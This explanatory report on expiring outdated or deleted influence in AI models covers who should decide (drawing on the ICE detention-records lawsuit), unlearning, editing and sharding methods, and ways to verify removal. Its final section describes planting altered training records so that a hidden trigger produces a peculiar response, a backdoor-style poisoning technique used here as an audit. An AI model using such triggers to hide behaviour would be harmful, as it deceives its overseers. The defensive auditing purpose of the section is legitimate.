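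### The immigration detention records case

In 2015 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) proposed retention periods for eleven types of records about the people it detains. It wanted to keep files on alleged sexual abuse for 20 years and files on detainees segregated from others for three. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021), ICE proposed to keep its reviews of deaths in custody permanently. The National Archives' appraiser, an independent reviewer, thought about 50 years would be enough, and ICE then reduced the period to 20.

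In the memo, the appraiser dismissed several types of record as having "little or no research value" and gave no reasons. When the National Archives invited comments in 2017, it received about 25,000, most supporting a single petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. It then lengthened several retention periods and decided to keep one of two overlapping sets of death reviews permanently. In a second round, two professors at Durham University submitted their research based on ICE documents and explained that scholars were already using records covered by the schedule. The National Archives replied that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future", and approved the schedule in December 2019.

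Two associations of historians and a watchdog group sued the following March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*. In March 2021 Judge Amit Mehta cancelled the approval for five types of record, including the sexual abuse and segregation files. He ruled that the National Archives had to consider the records' research value, and that an unexplained conclusion was not an adequate response to the people who had raised it, but he did not rule that the records had lasting value. He also noted that officials had once discarded records of how the government enforced the Chinese Exclusion Act, an old immigration law, and that historians now consider such records priceless.

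Mehta left the approval in place for reports on escapes because nobody had told the National Archives that the reports were valuable for research. The protection therefore depends on someone noticing a proposal and objecting in time. Open the Government (2021), a transparency group, used the ruling two months later to challenge other schedules for records of abuse and misconduct. If a developer changes what its model treats as current without announcing it, nobody has the chance to object in time.

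### Candidates for AI models

No law divides authority over training influence in this way. Federal records belong to the public, but a company owns its model, and historians can't ordinarily take the company to court for making it forget something. The comparison that follows considers who would be suited to each part of the decision: marking that something has lapsed, deciding what should happen to it, and carrying that out. Other people also need a way to object.

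Developers know, at least in outline, what they trained on, and only they can change the weights of a closed model. Like the FBI, they know the material best and have their own reasons to keep or remove it. Removal costs money, and a model may contain embarrassing information about its developer. Developers also have no special knowledge of medicine or constitutional law, so they could easily mistake a partial revision of a guideline for a complete one.

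**Regulators** can demand documents, and European data-protection authorities can already order erasure. They are meant to serve the public, but they answer to governments, which may also have history they want forgotten. They may also lack the staff. The FBI task force had access to the files and a judge setting deadlines, and it still needed most of a year to appraise one agency's files. A regulator with less access or less deadline pressure would probably rely on the developer's account.

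**The people described in the data** know best whether they still agree to its use, and often whether it is accurate. Their interest in privacy is legitimate, but a politician might use a right to have data removed to hide a scandal. They also can't see what a model has learned about them. One person's decision can affect someone else. For example, a chat about a sister's illness is partly the sister's business, and she may not know the chat exists.

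**Bodies that issue guidelines and retractions** know what they have replaced and why, so they are the best source for marking a lapse, but they aren't impartial. A journal may delay a retraction that would embarrass it, and a medical society whose old advice harmed patients might be glad if models forgot that advice altogether. These bodies also don't know who is using a model, so they can't tell whether a question about an old guideline comes from a patient choosing a treatment or a lawyer preparing a case.

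**Organisations that deploy models**, such as hospitals and the makers of health apps, know their users. They can choose between demotion and suppression, and often implement either one with search or filters. But they worry about liability, which gives them a reason to suppress too much, including old recommendations that their own auditors need.

**The public** knows of uses that no official has thought of, as the Durham professors did. But its attention is uneven. Thousands of people wrote about deaths and abuse in detention, and no one made a case for the escape reports. The number of comments is also poor evidence of value, since one organised petition can account for most of them. Mehta based the ruling on the comments' content about research, and a developer should also judge comments by their content.

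**The model itself** could help find candidates for expiry, for example by flagging when a user's document contradicts what it learned, but Thelwall's tests on retracted articles suggest that it would judge those candidates poorly. On moral questions, it would be using the norms it learned to judge those same norms. Whether a model has interests of its own is disputed, but even if it has none, letting it decide would be risky because anyone could feed it false notices that an accurate source had been withdrawn.

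### Removing too much and keeping too much

If a government replaced a true official account of a massacre with a false one, a developer that always followed the issuing body would demote the true account in favour of the false one. The rule should therefore let a body retire its own decisions, but not facts about the past. A parliament can replace a prime minister and a medical society can withdraw its advice, but neither can change the fact that she governed or that the society gave the advice.

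Erasure needs stronger safeguards than demotion, but publishing the decisions would help with both. The National Archives posts approved schedules online and permanently keeps the file on each appraisal, so that later critics can see the reasons. A developer could publish a similar register of what it has expired, who gave notice, and the reasons for each decision. For deleted conversations, it should publish only the rule and the number of cases, because describing someone's chat would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

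The opposite danger is that a developer never removes anything. Federal law requires agencies to keep records that have no approved schedule, so delay preserves the historical record. Applied to a model, the same default would reward a developer for putting off every decision. A developer will also complain about the expense of removing influence, unlike the FBI, which complained about the expense of keeping files.

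That complaint deserves consideration when it concerns erasure, but it is much weaker for demotion, which usually costs far less. A developer that objects to the cost should have to show its figures to a regulator or court. It should also have a deadline, because Greene got little from the government before he set firm dates.

### The four examples

On this analysis, the four running examples would divide as follows.

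| Example | Who marks the lapse | Who decides | Who carries it out | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former prime minister | The official record of appointments | The developer, through one rule for all offices | The developer, and deployers that use search | Anyone who finds an error |
| Revised treatment | The medical body that issued it | The deployer, with demotion as the developer's default | The deployer and the developer | Doctors, patients and other medical bodies |
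| Deleted conversation | The user | The law and the developer's published deadline, with a regulator or court settling disputes | The developer | The user, other people in the chat, and anyone who needs it as evidence |
| A wife's duty of obedience | Nobody with authority, so a scheduled review raises it | The developer, after public comment | The developer | Anyone, through an independent panel |

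The public should comment once on the rule for updating officeholders, and the developer can then apply it to every office on the day the official record changes. Holding a 45-day comment period each time a prime minister resigned would be unreasonable. The rule fails when the record is disputed, such as when two people claim an office after a contested election. The developer should then have the model report both claims without choosing between them.

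For the treatment, the medical body should mark the advice it has replaced and let people who know the setting choose between demotion and suppression. The body should not be able to demand erasure, because a patient harmed by the old advice may need to establish what it was.

A user who deletes a conversation shouldn't have to argue that it lacks research value, and nobody should appraise it. Her decision is enough to establish that the conversation's influence on the system has expired. The developer has the strongest financial reason to resist here, and the user can barely check what the developer did, so a regulator's power to inspect matters more in this case than in the other three.

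Authority over norms is the hardest to assign, because people disagree so much about when a norm has expired. If a regulator decided, the government would be choosing the moral views that millions of people hear from a model. Public opinion is also a doubtful basis for the decision, because it can change for the worse. The developer is a doubtful choice too, but it already makes such decisions whenever it writes a document to govern its model's behaviour, and it could at least explain them. It would publish a proposed change with its reasons, invite comments and answer the serious ones.

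An independent panel, similar to the one Rapport wanted for archives, could then do what Mehta did and check whether the developer had answered the objections, without ruling on what wives owe their husbands. Mehta could cancel an approval, but a panel appointed by the developer could only publish its disagreement, unless the developer had bound itself in advance to reconsider or a law required it to.

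## Methods for removing or overriding old influence

Once someone with authority has decided that an influence should end, the developer can choose from methods that range from training a new model without the expired data to adding a date to the prompt. The more thorough methods can erase the influence but are very expensive. Lighter methods are inexpensive and easy to reverse, but they leave the old influence in the weights.

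### Retraining without the data

The most thorough method is to remove the expired documents from the training set and train a new model from random starting weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) treat this as the standard for erasure in *Machine Unlearning*, and another method meets it only if it yields the same distribution of models. Inspecting a model's weights can't show whether the documents were erased, because two models with different weights may have learned from the same data. The best assurance of erasure is that the developer trained the model without those documents.

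Retraining even a small model takes a lot of computing. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model on 512 Nvidia H100 processors for three days, or about 37,000 processor-hours. The largest commercial models need far more. A developer can't repeat this for every deleted chat, but it can collect deletions and apply them all in the next full run, which takes about the same amount of computing whether it leaves out one document or a million.

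Retraining fails when the list of documents to remove is incomplete, for instance because it omits republished copies or text the old model wrote. It also doesn't demote old information, because demotion depends on keeping the old articles in the training data, with their dates.

### Sharded retraining

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training to reduce the computation needed to erase a record's influence. The developer divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The system combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. When someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

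Slicing saves more time. The developer feeds each shard to its model in slices and stores a copy of the weights before adding each one. If the withdrawn record was in the thirtieth slice, retraining can start from the copy made just before that slice. Slicing requires extra storage for all these copies.

With 20 shards of equal size, one deletion means retraining on 5 percent of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. If n deletions fall at random across S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

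$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{n}$$

If deletions fall at random across 20 equal shards, the expected share of shards containing deleted data is 64 percent after 20 deletions, 95 percent after 60 and 99.4 percent after 100. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards.

The experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices each. Compared with full retraining, SISA was 4.63 times as fast on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast. Much of the difference in speed is explained by the number of deletions, not the difficulty of the task. The tests involved 8, 18 and 39 deletions respectively, which by the formula would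 affect 34, 60 and 86 percent of the shards.

The loss of accuracy on ImageNet is a more serious problem. The correct label was among the system's five best guesses 19 percentage points less often, because each model had learned from only a twentieth of the photographs. Starting each model from one already trained on other pictures reduced the loss to about two points. But if someone withdrew one of those other pictures, the developer would have to retrain everything.

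To use sharding for a large language model, the developer would have to train 20 weak models and run them all for every answer. Sharding is more practical for smaller systems. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, a 2026 study of image classifiers, uses it to remove whole categories of pictures.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee also has a gap, since it holds only if people's deletion requests don't depend on the published model. In practice they often will, because a user who sees a chatbot repeat her address has good reason to ask for deletion. The paper shows how to extend the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another.

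Random division is also wasteful when a developer can predict which material people will withdraw. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version, for a company operating in several countries, that groups users by how likely they are to request deletion. A developer could likewise group training data by expected expiry, much as records managers file short-lived papers apart from permanent ones.

### Separable modules

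Developers can also build this grouping into a single model by using separable modules. Many language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so any document can influence any of them.

In FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues gave each dataset its own expert. They first trained a public model on general web text, leaving out pages that a classifier had labelled as news or creative writing. For each of seven further datasets, including news, Reddit posts and academic papers, they copied part of the public model and trained only the copy and its entry in the router. The developer can withdraw a dataset without retraining by deleting its expert and router entry.

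When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Separating the data does lower quality somewhat. In a version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, while a model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice the computation. The full version uses 20 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7 billion for the public model, so it takes more computation to run.

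Shi and colleagues describe the removal as complete, which is true of their basic version. Their best version also adjusts all the router entries together once the experts are in place, so after an expert is removed, the remaining entries still depend on it slightly. The developer could repeat this adjustment after each removal, or skip it and accept an average score of 51.3 instead of 52.4 on the full set of benchmarks.

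Deleting a single article takes more work than deleting the whole collection, because the developer has to retrain the expert without that article. In FlexOlmo, this takes 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used to train the public model.

Modules are harder to keep separate during the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the shared layers at that stage made their experts much worse. They instead let each expert's training change the shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. Their model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything. A developer could also replace its programming expert without retraining the others.

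However, deleting an expert does not remove all of its influence, because the averaged layers contain some influence from every expert. A developer who had kept each expert's version of the shared layers could compute a new average without the withdrawn one. The developer would then have to retrain the router, for which Morrison and colleagues needed only 5 percent of one stage's training data.

Modules can also be divided by date. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small language models, each on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2016, the system uses only the models trained on pages collected by then. It was about 3 percent more accurate on questions tied to a date than ordinary models several times the size of each module, but 5.6 percent worse on general tests than a single model trained on all the pages.

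This design keeps newer facts out of answers about the past, which helps a model report history correctly. It does less to keep old facts out of answers about the present, because all six models contribute to those. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by when they were collected, not when they were written, so a page from 2014 that was still online in 2023 could enter the newest module.

*EMO* (2026) describes a model whose modules form during training instead of following categories that people chose. This may suit a developer who wants to run only part of a model, but it is less useful for expiry. If nobody assigned a document to a module, deleting a module isn't guaranteed to remove the document's influence.

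### Approximate unlearning

Most existing models have neither shards nor separable modules. Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little further, so that it gets worse at the forget set and stays good at everything else. A common version looks for new weights θ′ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in F}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(a \mid q)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in R}\big[\log p_{\theta'}(a \mid q)\big]$$

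Here F is the forget set, R is a set of examples to retain, and each example consists of a question q and its answer a. Minimising the first part raises the model's error on the forget set by making those answers less probable. The second part keeps the error low on the retained examples, and λ sets the weight given to them. Researchers call this method gradient difference.

The first part has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering an answer's probability long after the model has stopped giving it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) addresses this by comparing the new model with the original and lowering an answer's probability more weakly once it is far below its original value.

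Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for removing claims from two models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 438 claims came from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted articles, all from a collection used to train OLMo models. For each claim, they generated up to eight questions and divided them into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set and checked whether it also forgot the answers to the other. If the claim itself were gone, the model should do worse on both sets.

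They also checked for damage using questions about claims in papers that the originals cite, and using MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the retracted papers, where both methods included a term for retained examples.

| Model | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims in cited papers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
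| OLMo before unlearning | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo, NPO | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama before unlearning | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama, NPO | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference did little damage to other knowledge, while versions without a term for retained examples did more. But it mostly taught the models to fail particular questions. OLMo's accuracy on the questions used for unlearning fell by almost half, yet it still answered 78.5 percent of the others correctly. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress the wording they train on without removing the claim.

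The paper's conclusion omits an exception, Llama with NPO. The effect clearly spread to the other questions there, including for the medical papers. But the model's general knowledge score fell by 14 points in one case and 17 in the other, and it forgot many claims in the cited papers of the retracted set.

Llama's score of 12.8 percent is lower than guessing would produce, so it isn't evidence of erasure either. The questions offer a choice of answers, and a model that had never read the papers should guess roughly a quarter or more of them correctly. Llama had apparently learned to avoid the right answers, or had stopped answering in the expected form. Paul and colleagues' examples of successful forgetting include models that answer "false" to a statement the paper supports, but denying a finding is not the same as never having learned it.

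The study did not include a model trained without the retracted papers, so it is unknown how many questions such a model would have answered correctly. The researchers kept only questions that OLMo could already answer, and some may have been answerable from the wording alone, an ability that unlearning could not be expected to remove. They also tested only small models and 91 retracted papers.

Approximate unlearning can run on a single processor, as it did in most of these experiments. At present it is best regarded as suppression, since the model often still produces the claim when the prompt is reworded. It is a poor fit for demotion, because a model that has lost the retracted claim can't explain what the journal retracted.

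### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing replaces a particular fact by directly changing a small part of a model's weights. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) explain in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* that some layers of a model work roughly like a lookup table. The layer turns a subject, such as "the prime minister of Canada", into a list of numbers k, called a key. Multiplying the key by a table of weights W gives an output that helps produce the prime minister's name.

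Suppose v is the output that would produce her successor's name. The editor computes a change to the weights

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\; k^{\top}\left(C + kk^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

and adds it to W. The factor v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. C summarises the keys of many unrelated facts, in practice a sample of 100,000 from Wikipedia, which the edit should disturb as little as possible. The whole change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. It pushes every output in the same direction, strongly if the input resembles k and weakly if it doesn't.

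This explains why facts that follow from the edited one often stay the same. If a user asks which office the successor holds, the subject is now his name, which has a different key, so the edit may barely affect the answer. The model could then name him as prime minister and, in the next reply, describe him as leader of the opposition. The formula also contains no date, so the edit replaces the former prime minister's name without recording that it was once correct. Editing therefore doesn't demote the old fact, and it doesn't erase it either, because other parts of the model may still reflect the old articles.

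Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, studied these side effects in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They compared a recent editing method with an unlearning method set up to teach a replacement fact. In their count of failures, editing more often changed related facts that should have stayed the same (35 percent, compared with 15 percent for unlearning), while unlearning more often left the old fact in place (35 percent, compared with 20 percent for editing). Questions that reversed a relation, such as asking which country has Paris as its capital after asking for the capital of France, often brought out the old answer.

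Editing was also slower than unlearning, taking about six hours for a thousand examples on one H100 processor, compared with about twelve minutes. With ten examples, editing raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the updated facts to only 25 percent, the same as guessing among four options.

Editing facts one at a time works particularly poorly when the goal is to remove a person from a model altogether. Han and colleagues found that separate edits to facts about the actor Jackie Chan pushed the weights in conflicting directions and left some facts intact. They computed one joint change from many facts and rewordings, with "unknown" as the new answer, and report more complete forgetting. This method might suit a private person who objects to a model storing facts about her, but not a former prime minister.

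Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared editing and unlearning on the same task. They used a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about invented authors, and tried to remove a tenth of them. Because the authors are fictional, it was possible to train a reference model that had never seen those facts. They tested three editing methods against four unlearning methods:

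- ROME makes rank-one changes like the one above.
- WISE stores its edits in a separate memory and consults them when needed.
- IKE changes no weights and puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt.

They tried the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and a polite evasion as new answers. They then used a statistical test to compare each result with the reference model, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting. They also scored how well the model still handled everything else. The table shows the two editing results that passed and two of the unlearning methods.

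| Method | p-value | Score on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.614 |
| IKE with wrong answers | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| ROME with "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| Gradient difference | Below 0.001 | 0.589 |
| Gradient ascent (no retained examples) | Below 0.001 | 0.000 |

ROME passed the test but ruined the model's other abilities, and with longer replacement answers it sometimes left the model unable to reply at all. WISE preserved those abilities but failed to make the model forget, because the tested version did not apply its edits when the model wrote freely. None of the four unlearning methods passed.

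Gradient difference failed partly because it lowered the probability of the correct answers too far. The reference model gave those answers an average probability of 0.148, since a model can make plausible guesses about authors who were not in its training data. After gradient difference, the average was practically zero. A value that low shows that the model was trained on the answers, because a model that had not been would give them a higher probability.

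IKE, which uses prompting and leaves the model's weights unchanged, gave the best result. Hossain and Kagal acknowledge that it offers no protection if a user can access the model's underlying knowledge. Even in the test, the model with IKE assigned correct answers an average probability of 0.386, well above the reference model's. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that prompting can suppress facts than that editing can remove them.

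### Continued training on new data

Developers can also keep training an existing model on newer text. This is a natural way to teach the model the name of a new prime minister or a revised guideline, but it has no built-in way to remove what the model learned before.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of model updates. They trained models with one and three billion parameters on web pages from May 2013, then updated them with each of the next 113 monthly collections. Models that saw only new pages became much worse at predicting old ones. The remedy was replay, which mixes older text into each update. In one version, half the text in each update came from the current month and the rest came in equal shares from all earlier months.

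A single model trained with replay and a gradually falling learning rate, which makes later updates smaller, roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years or so, while using 2.6 times less computation. That saving is a strong argument for continued training, but replay reinforces outdated knowledge along with knowledge worth keeping. For example, a guideline from 2015 would go back into the training mix every month, long after a newer one had replaced it.

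The effect of replaying old text depended on how fast a subject changes. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s whose older pages are still useful. It hurt performance on PyTorch, a library first released in 2016, and on the programming forum Stack Overflow, more so when the share of old text was larger. Li and colleagues based these results on how well the models predicted text, and could not get clear results from tests of whether the models answered correctly.

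A developer could instead replay old text selectively. Models trained without replay did about as well as models trained with it on Wikipedia facts that had not changed, probably because newer pages repeat such facts anyway. Replay is therefore most useful for text that is still valid but rarely repeated. Li and colleagues suggest filtering the old text and adding dates to it. The filter could follow a retention schedule that excludes superseded guidelines, or includes them only with a notice that names the replacement.

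Stored old data may expire and need removal. After a deleted chat is removed from the replay collection, the model may gradually become less likely to reproduce it as training continues. Continued training can also help demote old information if the new text includes dates, but it doesn't guarantee that the old influence will ever reach zero.

### Retrieval and dates in the prompt

The lightest methods change only what the model reads before it answers. The system can look up a current document, state today's date, or instruct the model not to discuss something. Each adds a little computation per question, and a correction can take effect within minutes after a new guideline is published.

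These methods suit demotion best, because a dated collection can hold both the old rule and the new one, as with the German statutes. A date alone can't supply a fact that the weights lack, and retrieval fails if the search returns the old document.

Prompts and filters can also suppress material, but a filter that stops a model from mentioning a user's illness may need a record of the illness to match against. The developer would then be storing an additional record about a user who had asked for deletion.

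### Choosing a method for each example

A light method is appropriate when a model still treats a former prime minister as the current one. The system should consult a dated list of office-holders whenever a question depends on who holds an office, and the developer should keep dated articles about her in the next training set. Editing her name out of the weights would be a temporary fix at best, since the model might contradict itself about her successor and lose the fact that she governed.

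A tool for doctors can use retrieval from a dated collection of guidelines to show both the old and new recommendations for the revised treatment. An app for patients could search only current guidelines, but it would also need to filter its answers, because the model might still supply the old dose from memory. If the developer continues training the model, they should leave the old guideline out of replay unless they include the notice of its replacement with it.

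Only training without the deleted conversation can meet the user's request in full. With random shards, deletions from thousands of users would soon affect every shard. A better design puts the conversations that users have made available for training in a separate module and retrains it once a year without the deleted ones, which would meet the twelve-month limit in the sample schedule. Such a module would probably need the changes to shared layers that Morrison and colleagues describe, so the developer would have to keep each module's version of those layers. A developer whose model doesn't separate these conversations from other training data can only suppress the deleted conversation until the next full retraining.

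There is no forget set, single editable key or separate module for the assumption that a wife owes her husband obedience. The most promising method is further training on the reasons for a newer norm and on examples of advice that applies it, since Anthropic's experiments found that training on reasons changed behaviour more than training on correct behaviour alone. If the developer also replays nineteenth-century fiction, it could add commentary that places the attitude in its period, so that the model keeps learning what people believed then without learning to assume that a woman asking for advice believes it too.

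## How expiry can be verified

After a developer retrains, edits or filters a model, someone has to check that the change worked, and a test designed for one aim can give the wrong result for another. A model that never mentions a former prime minister would pass a test of suppression but fail a test of demotion, because it couldn't say who governed during her term. A filter that blocks every mention of a user's illness would also pass a test of suppression, even though the model's weights would be the same as before she deleted her chat.

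### Dated and undated questions for demotion

Testing whether an outdated fact has been demoted requires several kinds of questions about it. If a prime minister has left office, the model should give her successor's name when the question is undated, her name when it concerns a day in her term, and both names when it concerns the change of office. Some prompts should depend on the fact without asking for it, such as a request to draft a letter to the head of government, because a model may give the new name when asked and still address the letter to the former prime minister.

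Dated and undated questions reveal different failures. A model with an edited fact may get the undated question right and the historical one wrong, since the edit contains no date. Most of the models that had learned about Vietnam's provincial reform often needed a date in the question before they gave only the new province. The test should also include offices that have not changed hands, because otherwise a model that had learned to name a successor for everyone would get a perfect score.

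The historical half of the test is easy for the assumption that a wife owes her husband obedience. The model should be able to explain this duty to a student reading a Victorian novel. To test the model's advice, researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a husband or a wife is asking. If the model mentions the spouse's consent more often when a wife asks about a job in another city, the assumption still affects its advice. Researchers need many pairs because answers vary by chance.

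### Tests with outdated answer keys

The test itself can also be out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers change over time and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, the answer keys differed from the search results on 24 to 64 percent of these questions, depending on the test. One key still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

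A model that has learned the current answer is marked wrong on such a question. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for this reason on 17 to 24 percent of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 9 to 15 percent for the older and smaller Llama 2 7B. A model's score could therefore fall after its developer had successfully demoted thousands of facts, as happened with the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE.

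The highest figure for outdated answers, 64 percent on the yes-or-no test BoolQ, is probably too high. Random guesses would disagree with the answer key only about half the time, so real changes in the world probably don't account for all of it. Search mistakes are a likelier explanation for some of it. When reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about one in ten did not match the evidence the system had found. The figures for the other four tests, 24 to 37 percent, are more believable.

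Each question in a test of expiry needs its own expiry date, after which someone rechecks the answer. An expired question can still test whether the model knows history. For example, "Which country is the most populous?" can become "Which country was the most populous in 2023?", though someone has to confirm that the old answer was right for that year.

### Varied wording for suppression

Suppression concerns only what a model produces, so testers can check for it using the model's answers alone, provided they vary the wording of their questions. Paul and colleagues' unlearned models often failed the questions used to train them but answered other questions about the same claims. Testers should therefore use wording that the developer did not train or filter on, and include other languages, indirect questions and long conversations.

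Suppose the developer of a health app asks 300 independent questions about a condition whose treatment has changed, and no answer contains the old dose. If the true rate of outdated answers is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes with no outdated answers, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 questions. A limit of 1 percent may be too loose for medicine. An app that answers 50,000 dosing questions a day could give almost 500 outdated doses a day and still pass the test one time in twenty. At about 115 a day, it would pass half the time.

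The limit holds only for prompts of the kind tested. If all 300 were short English questions that named the condition, the result does not cover a patient who describes her symptoms in Vietnamese. The prompts also have to be independent, which repeats of the same question are not. Ku and Siddiqui analysed data that include two sets of 300 answers, each made by asking two models about 50 cases three times. In each set, the decision varied between repetitions in only 2 of the 100 combinations of model and case, and they warn against treating the 300 answers as independent. If the health app's developer had asked 100 questions three times each and the answers hardly varied, the limit would be about 3 percent.

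A model that passes its expiry tests may still produce the outdated fact later. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that facts removed by editing or unlearning often resurface when the same text reaches the model in an unusual form. Further training can also bring them back. The risk is greatest for models with published weights, because the developer no longer controls how people run or modify them. Baser and colleagues could make removal more robust only by disturbing more of the model's related knowledge. Developers should repeat their tests after every update and should not promise that nobody will recover the fact from a published model.

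### A formal definition of erasure

Erasure is a claim about what a model would have been, so a test needs a comparison with models that never trained on the data. Xue and colleagues present a definition based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning method. U achieves (ε, δ)-certified forgetting if, for every set S of possible models,

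$$P\big(U(A(D), D, F) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D \setminus F) \in S\big) + \delta$$

$$P\big(A(D \setminus F) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(U(A(D), D, F) \in S\big) + \delta$$

Any property a model might have must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining from scratch on D∖F, the training data without the forget set. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference.

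Perhaps 2 percent of models retrained without a certain user's chat would still mention her illness when someone asks about her by name, because they guess or learned it elsewhere. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, at most about 2.2 percent of unlearned models may do so. If both numbers are zero, the two probabilities must be equal, which is the standard Bourtoule and colleagues set for erasure. If ε is 5, a property found in 0.5 percent of retrained models could appear in 74 percent of unlearned ones. A developer that describes its unlearning as certified should therefore publish both ε and δ.

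The second inequality rules out overcorrection, such as the unnaturally low probabilities that gradient difference gave to correct answers in Hossain and Kagal's experiment.

To prove that a method meets the definition, researchers typically calculate how far the resulting weights can be from retrained ones, then add enough random noise to hide the gap. Many of these proofs assume that the training loss has a simple shape with a single lowest point, which isn't true of language models. Newer proofs relax this assumption, but Xue and colleagues judge that the approach still scales poorly. They add that for large language models, there is usually no retrained model to compare against. They suggest retraining only a small part of the system to provide a local comparison. This would be easiest for a developer that had kept users' conversations in a separate module, since it could retrain that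 module without the deleted chat.

A model can meet this definition and still reveal a user's illness if its training data includes her posts about it on a public forum. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) therefore tests models on similar examples as well as the deleted one, before and after unlearning. If the model can still produce the content, the developer should tell the user why.

### Membership tests

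Without a retrained model for comparison, auditors must rely on indirect signs. A membership test estimates whether a record was in the training data by checking how the model responds to it, such as whether its confidence is unusually high. If the test classifies a deleted record as absent from the training data, the auditor counts it as forgotten. Some versions need only the model's answers, which makes them attractive to outsiders, but many also require the auditor to train several other models to learn what a normal response looks like.

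Xue and colleagues report that these tests work best on unusual records, which models tend to memorise, and often miss failures to forget typical ones. A chat that contains a rare surname and an unusual illness might stand out, but a request for a lasagne recipe resembles thousands of other chats, so the model would respond to it with much the same confidence whether or not that chat still influenced it.

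A membership test can also miss a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets, with retraining runs that each left out one example, so the example was certain to be absent. When they limited the false-alarm rate, the test missed many of these deletions. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the test detected the deletion only when it drew on internal information that the model's final predictions don't use. Other deletions did not show up in anything they measured.

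Part of the difficulty is that the test has to tell one deletion from another. Suppose an auditor wants to recognise any of n possible deletions, using scores that are weighted sums of r independent features of the models. Each score should react strongly to its own deletion and at most a fraction ρ as strongly to any other. Luo, Yin and colleagues prove that this requires

$$r \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^{2}}$$

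With a million records and ρ at 0.1, the auditor needs at least 100 independent features, so a check that uses only the model's accuracy and a few confidence scores cannot recognise every deletion, whatever weights the auditor chooses.

A check can also miss partial deletion. If a user asks a developer to remove two chats and the developer removes only one, a score that tracks only the removed chat will indicate complete success. An auditor who calibrated the check on unrelated deletions would not notice, so the calibration has to include partial deletions.

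### Planted markers

Another approach is to mark the data before training. A user adds altered records that teach the model to give a peculiar response to a hidden trigger. After asking for her data to be deleted, she tries the trigger. If the model still gives that response, her records are still having an effect. She needs only ordinary access to the model to run this test. WaterDrum, a version for language models, puts a statistical watermark into the text. Models trained on that text produce a faint trace of the watermark, which only the holder of a private key can detect.

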